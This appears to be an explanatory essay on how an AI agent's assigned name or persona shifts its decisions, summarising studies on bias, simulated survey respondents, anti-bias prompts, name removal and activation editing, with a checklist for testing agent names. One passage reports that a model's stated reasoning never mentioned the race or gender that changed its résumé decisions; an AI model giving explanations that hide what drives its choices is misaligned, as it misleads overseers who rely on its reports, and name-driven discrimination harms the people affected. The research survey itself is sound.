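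The evidence on bare names does not yet show which of the four explanations is right. Joseph and Kelly gambled almost identically, which is compatible with all of them, since the names may have selected no distinct character, suggested no expected result, disturbed the output equally or left nothing to infer. The rest of the prompt may also weaken a name's effect. When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait inside a full personal profile, it had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had by itself in models without post-training. A purchasing agent's prompt usually also contains a budget, a deadline and pages of company rules, so testing the agent's name in a short prompt may overstate the name's effect at work.

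## When a change is a fault, and what reduces it

Suppose a developer finds that the purchasing agent accepts the $190 offer in 74% of runs when it is named Emily and 70% when it is named Lakisha. The argument for calling this a fault is that a decision should not depend on anything irrelevant to it, and the agent's name is irrelevant to buying chairs.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who tested whether names and favorite colors affect answers to exam questions, explicitly adopt this norm. For example, a model named Gustavo should do as well at mathematics as a model with no name. The norm is easy to apply to exam questions because each has a correct answer, but it is harder to apply to the chairs, where a sensible buyer could accept $190 or hold out for less.

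### An agent, a character and a respondent

The purchasing agent's name is irrelevant if the developer chose it only so that colleagues would have something to call it. The name would be relevant if the company gave its toughest negotiators one set of names and its friendliest another, because it would then indicate how the agent should negotiate.

A name's influence can be a fault even when it only settles a choice between two equally reasonable options. Something irrelevant has to settle such a choice, and few people would call it a fault when the random draw of tokens does so. But random draws tend to even out over many purchases, and the effect of a name does not. Over 1,000 purchases of forty chairs, four extra percentage points of acceptance mean about 40 more deals at $190 a chair. If the supplier would have agreed to $180 each time, the name costs the company $16,000.

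A game character's name can be part of the task. Players of a detective game set in the 1920s may expect Lady Mildred to be more formal than a dockworker called Jack, and a designer would want the names to affect how the model plays them. But in Werewolf, names such as Scott and Mildred only tell the players apart, so a vote that depends on them is a fault, by the same argument as for the chairs.

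The argument that a change is a fault is weakest for a simulated survey respondent, because the researcher adds the persona in order to change the answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) treats demographic features as part of the situation in which a person chooses. In one example, a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city is asked what matters most in a job. A model that gives the same answer whatever the person's age cannot reproduce any difference between young and old people.

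Whether a result is a success or a fault therefore depends on the setting. In Aher and colleagues' ultimatum game, players titled "Mr." accepted a $2 offer from a "Ms." much more often than a "Ms." accepted one from a "Mr." This difference would be useful in a simulation if real players behaved the same way, but a company would not want it in its purchasing agent.

### Realistic differences and caricatures

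A simulation can also exaggerate differences. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men support a policy. A model that reports 55% for both understates the gap by 10 percentage points, while one that reports 90% of women and 20% of men overstates it by 60. So even when a simulation should reproduce real group differences, some of the differences a model produces can be faults.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, looked for such caricatures. They collected answers from 3,200 people and four models, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations.

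One question was about what it is like to have a given identity in American society. With four models and six measures of similarity, each identity had 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The problem did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive, a task on which identity made little difference.

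The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three points. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But the models' wording was less varied too. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers were incoherent but still less varied in meaning than people's.

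Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Text on the internet rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which hides disagreement within a group. Names such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did, but a gap remained. If the goal is only a wider range of answers, personas with random details, such as owning a cat called George, worked at least as well as demographic ones on most of the models.

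All four models date from 2023, and the experiment compared written opinions, not decisions. A model that represents a group's opinions accurately might still get the group's decisions wrong. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives a formal version of this point, in which two people with the same beliefs and goals can follow different rules for turning them into actions. Researchers who want simulated buyers to haggle like real ones therefore have to compare how the two haggle.

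### Unfair or only unreliable

An agent that accepts worse prices under some names than under others is unreliable. The difference raises a question of fairness only if it follows the social group the names suggest, as when the agent accepts worse prices under most Black-sounding names than under most White-sounding ones. There is no such pattern if it accepts worse prices as Emily and Jamal but not as Kristen or Lakisha.

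Even then, the company that pays for the chairs may be the only one harmed. The effect becomes discrimination if the agent takes the name of the person it serves. A shopping service whose agents negotiate under their customers' names, such as "Jamal" or "Greg", could charge one group of customers more even if it never judges the customers themselves.

A model can be unreliable without being unfair, for example when its performance changes with a persona's favorite color, which carries no stereotype about ability. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant names or colors significantly affected between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The effect reached 59% of tasks for names in Llama 3.1 8B and for colors in Llama 3.1 70B.

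The low end of that range could be chance, because the researchers used the worst color for each task. If each of six colors had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop and the comparisons were independent, about 14% of tasks would show at least one, which is too few to explain 59%.

In AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues found two cases in which a model's scores varied widely between names but no group consistently came last, and four in which scores shifted slightly with race and gender. A developer who checks only the average gap between groups, or only how much scores vary between names, would miss one of these problems.

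### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard the name. The best tests of this instruction concern people the model is judging. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 yes-or-no cases, such as loan applications, from an earlier dataset and gave each applicant one of eight combinations of race and gender. They also ran every case without either attribute to see how the model would decide without that information.

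The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from these blind answers. The unit is the logit, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A shift of 1.34 logits would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
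| Consider only a version of the case without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Yet most of them reduced the average differences between groups, and with the last one the remaining differences were no longer significant. The instructions made the models somewhat fairer but less reliable. The figures may overstate the practical harm, because when a model strongly favors one answer, a shift of several logits may not change it. A drop from 10 logits to 6 leaves the chance of "yes" above 99%.

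Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in realistic prompts. They had models screen real résumés under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of principles. In bare prompts, the instructions left almost no gap between groups. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

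With these details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions. They consistently favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the prompt included Meta's description and the models answered only "yes" or "no", GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

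Part of the increase may come from harder decisions, because a name can more easily change a decision that could go either way. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the bare prompts and about 40% in the realistic ones. If the name had shifted the odds of acceptance equally in both settings, an 11-point gap at 40% would correspond to about 5 points at 87%. The measured gap in the bare prompts was only 2 points, so the added details probably strengthened the effect, though by less than the rise from 2 to 11 points would imply.

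The models' explanations did not reveal these effects. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The name "Emily" may therefore affect the purchasing agent's decisions even if its reasoning doesn't mention the name.

There is less evidence that asking the model to reconsider reduces bias. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to assign words to Sara or John, and it gave "children" to Sara and "salary" to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated each exchange more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure whether the question makes decisions less biased. A model might also admit to stereotyping when its answer contained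 none.

### Taking the information away

Removing the name works better than telling the model to ignore it, provided nothing else in the prompt reveals the same information. Other details on a résumé often reveal it. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college alumni group, models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

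Christian and Mazor tried letting the model consult a copy of itself that saw the case without race or gender. When they supplied the copy's answer, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen usually followed it. Their decisions were closer to those made without race or gender than when no remedy was used, and no significant group differences remained. The models did less well when they had to consult the copy themselves. GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and Qwen often gave its copy pronouns that revealed the applicant's gender. Ordinary software that deletes references to race and gender would be more dependable.

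A developer with access to a model's internals can instead edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for Black and White people, and for men and women, in a set of invented cases. The difference between two such averages gives a direction $u$, scaled to length 1, that represents race or gender. For each activation $v$, they then calculated

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After this edit, every applicant has the same value, $b$, along that direction, and the rest of the activation stays the same. In four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. The edit also worked when only the college hinted at race. Scores on the MMLU exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

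The edit had a larger side effect in the realistic prompts. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But treating every applicant like those of the favored race and gender would raise the average rate by only half the sum of the race and gender gaps. If both gaps were 12 points, the rise would be 12 points, which is still less than Gemma's 13.5. An employer could end up with a screening tool that is fairer but applies a noticeably different standard for accepting applicants.

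### Remedies tested on the agent's own persona

Those remedies all concern people being judged or described. There is less evidence on a model's own persona, and it mostly concerns exam questions. Gupta and colleagues tried adding three instructions on GPT-3.5: not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. None narrowed the accuracy gaps much, and the last one widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions helped considerably, but requires knowing the subject in advance.

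Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the only one of these tests that used bare names. They told models that irrelevant attributes should not influence their answers, had them answer without the persona and then revise in character, or combined the two. These methods brought the effect of names and colors closer to zero in the two largest models (70 and 72 billion parameters) but lowered the performance of smaller ones. Revising a first answer also weakened effects that a developer might want, such as a persona with little schooling knowing less. The methods may also help with current models, many of which are more capable, but nobody has shown that they work for decisions such as whether to accept an offer.

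Assigning a kinder personality is not a dependable remedy either. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) assigned personality traits to three models and measured how they wrote about different groups. The traits changed the overall tone but did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. If a friendly persona makes a model ten points warmer about everyone, the gaps stay the same. Similarly, a recruiter persona with fairness training barely changed the salary gap between men and women.

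Only one study has directly tested internal editing on an agent's own gender and age. In *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, Ma (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B play 1,000 dictator games as a man or woman aged 20 to 60. Ma found the direction in the activations that separated male from female personas, and removed its overlap with age and the other conditions. Ma then kept only the part of this direction that pointed towards giving more or less money, and added a multiple of it while the model decided. Ma reports that such changes can substantially alter how a persona relates to the decision.

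Adding the part that Ma kept may not close the gap between male and female personas. That part is, by construction, a multiple of the direction for giving money, so adding it pushes both the same way and could make every agent more generous without narrowing the gap. Setting all personas to the same midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did for applicants, would address the gap more directly. Pushing a model away from a trait may also work less well than pushing it towards one. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism raised average giving from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, while steering away from it had weaker and less predictable effects.

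### A check before naming an agent

A developer who wants to call the purchasing agent Emily can test the name against the controls described earlier: no name, a filler sentence, "Agent 7" and a range of human names. The test should use the agent's full working prompt, including the company's rules, because the anti-bias instructions that worked in bare prompts failed in longer ones. It should also include offers that the agent accepts about half the time, because a name can shift the acceptance rate most on those.

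Before running the test, the developer should decide how large a shift would matter. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points. With 4,000 runs as Emily and 4,000 without a name, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 points on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of up to 2.8 points would rule out a shift larger than the limit. The runs can cover many different offers, as long as every arm includes the same ones.

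| Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The test rules out a shift above the limit | Use the name |
| The filler changes decisions as much as the name does | Make the instructions more specific, since the agent is sensitive to wording |
| Emily differs from most other human names | Choose another name and test it |
| Human names in general differ from "Agent 7", or one group of names differs from another | Keep human names out of the prompt that makes the decision |

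The agent can make its decisions without a name in its prompt, and the email software can add "Emily" to the signature afterwards. The software also has to remove the name from incoming messages, because a supplier's "Dear Emily" would put it back in the prompt. These steps protect only the agent's own decisions, so the supplier may still quote a different price because of the name.
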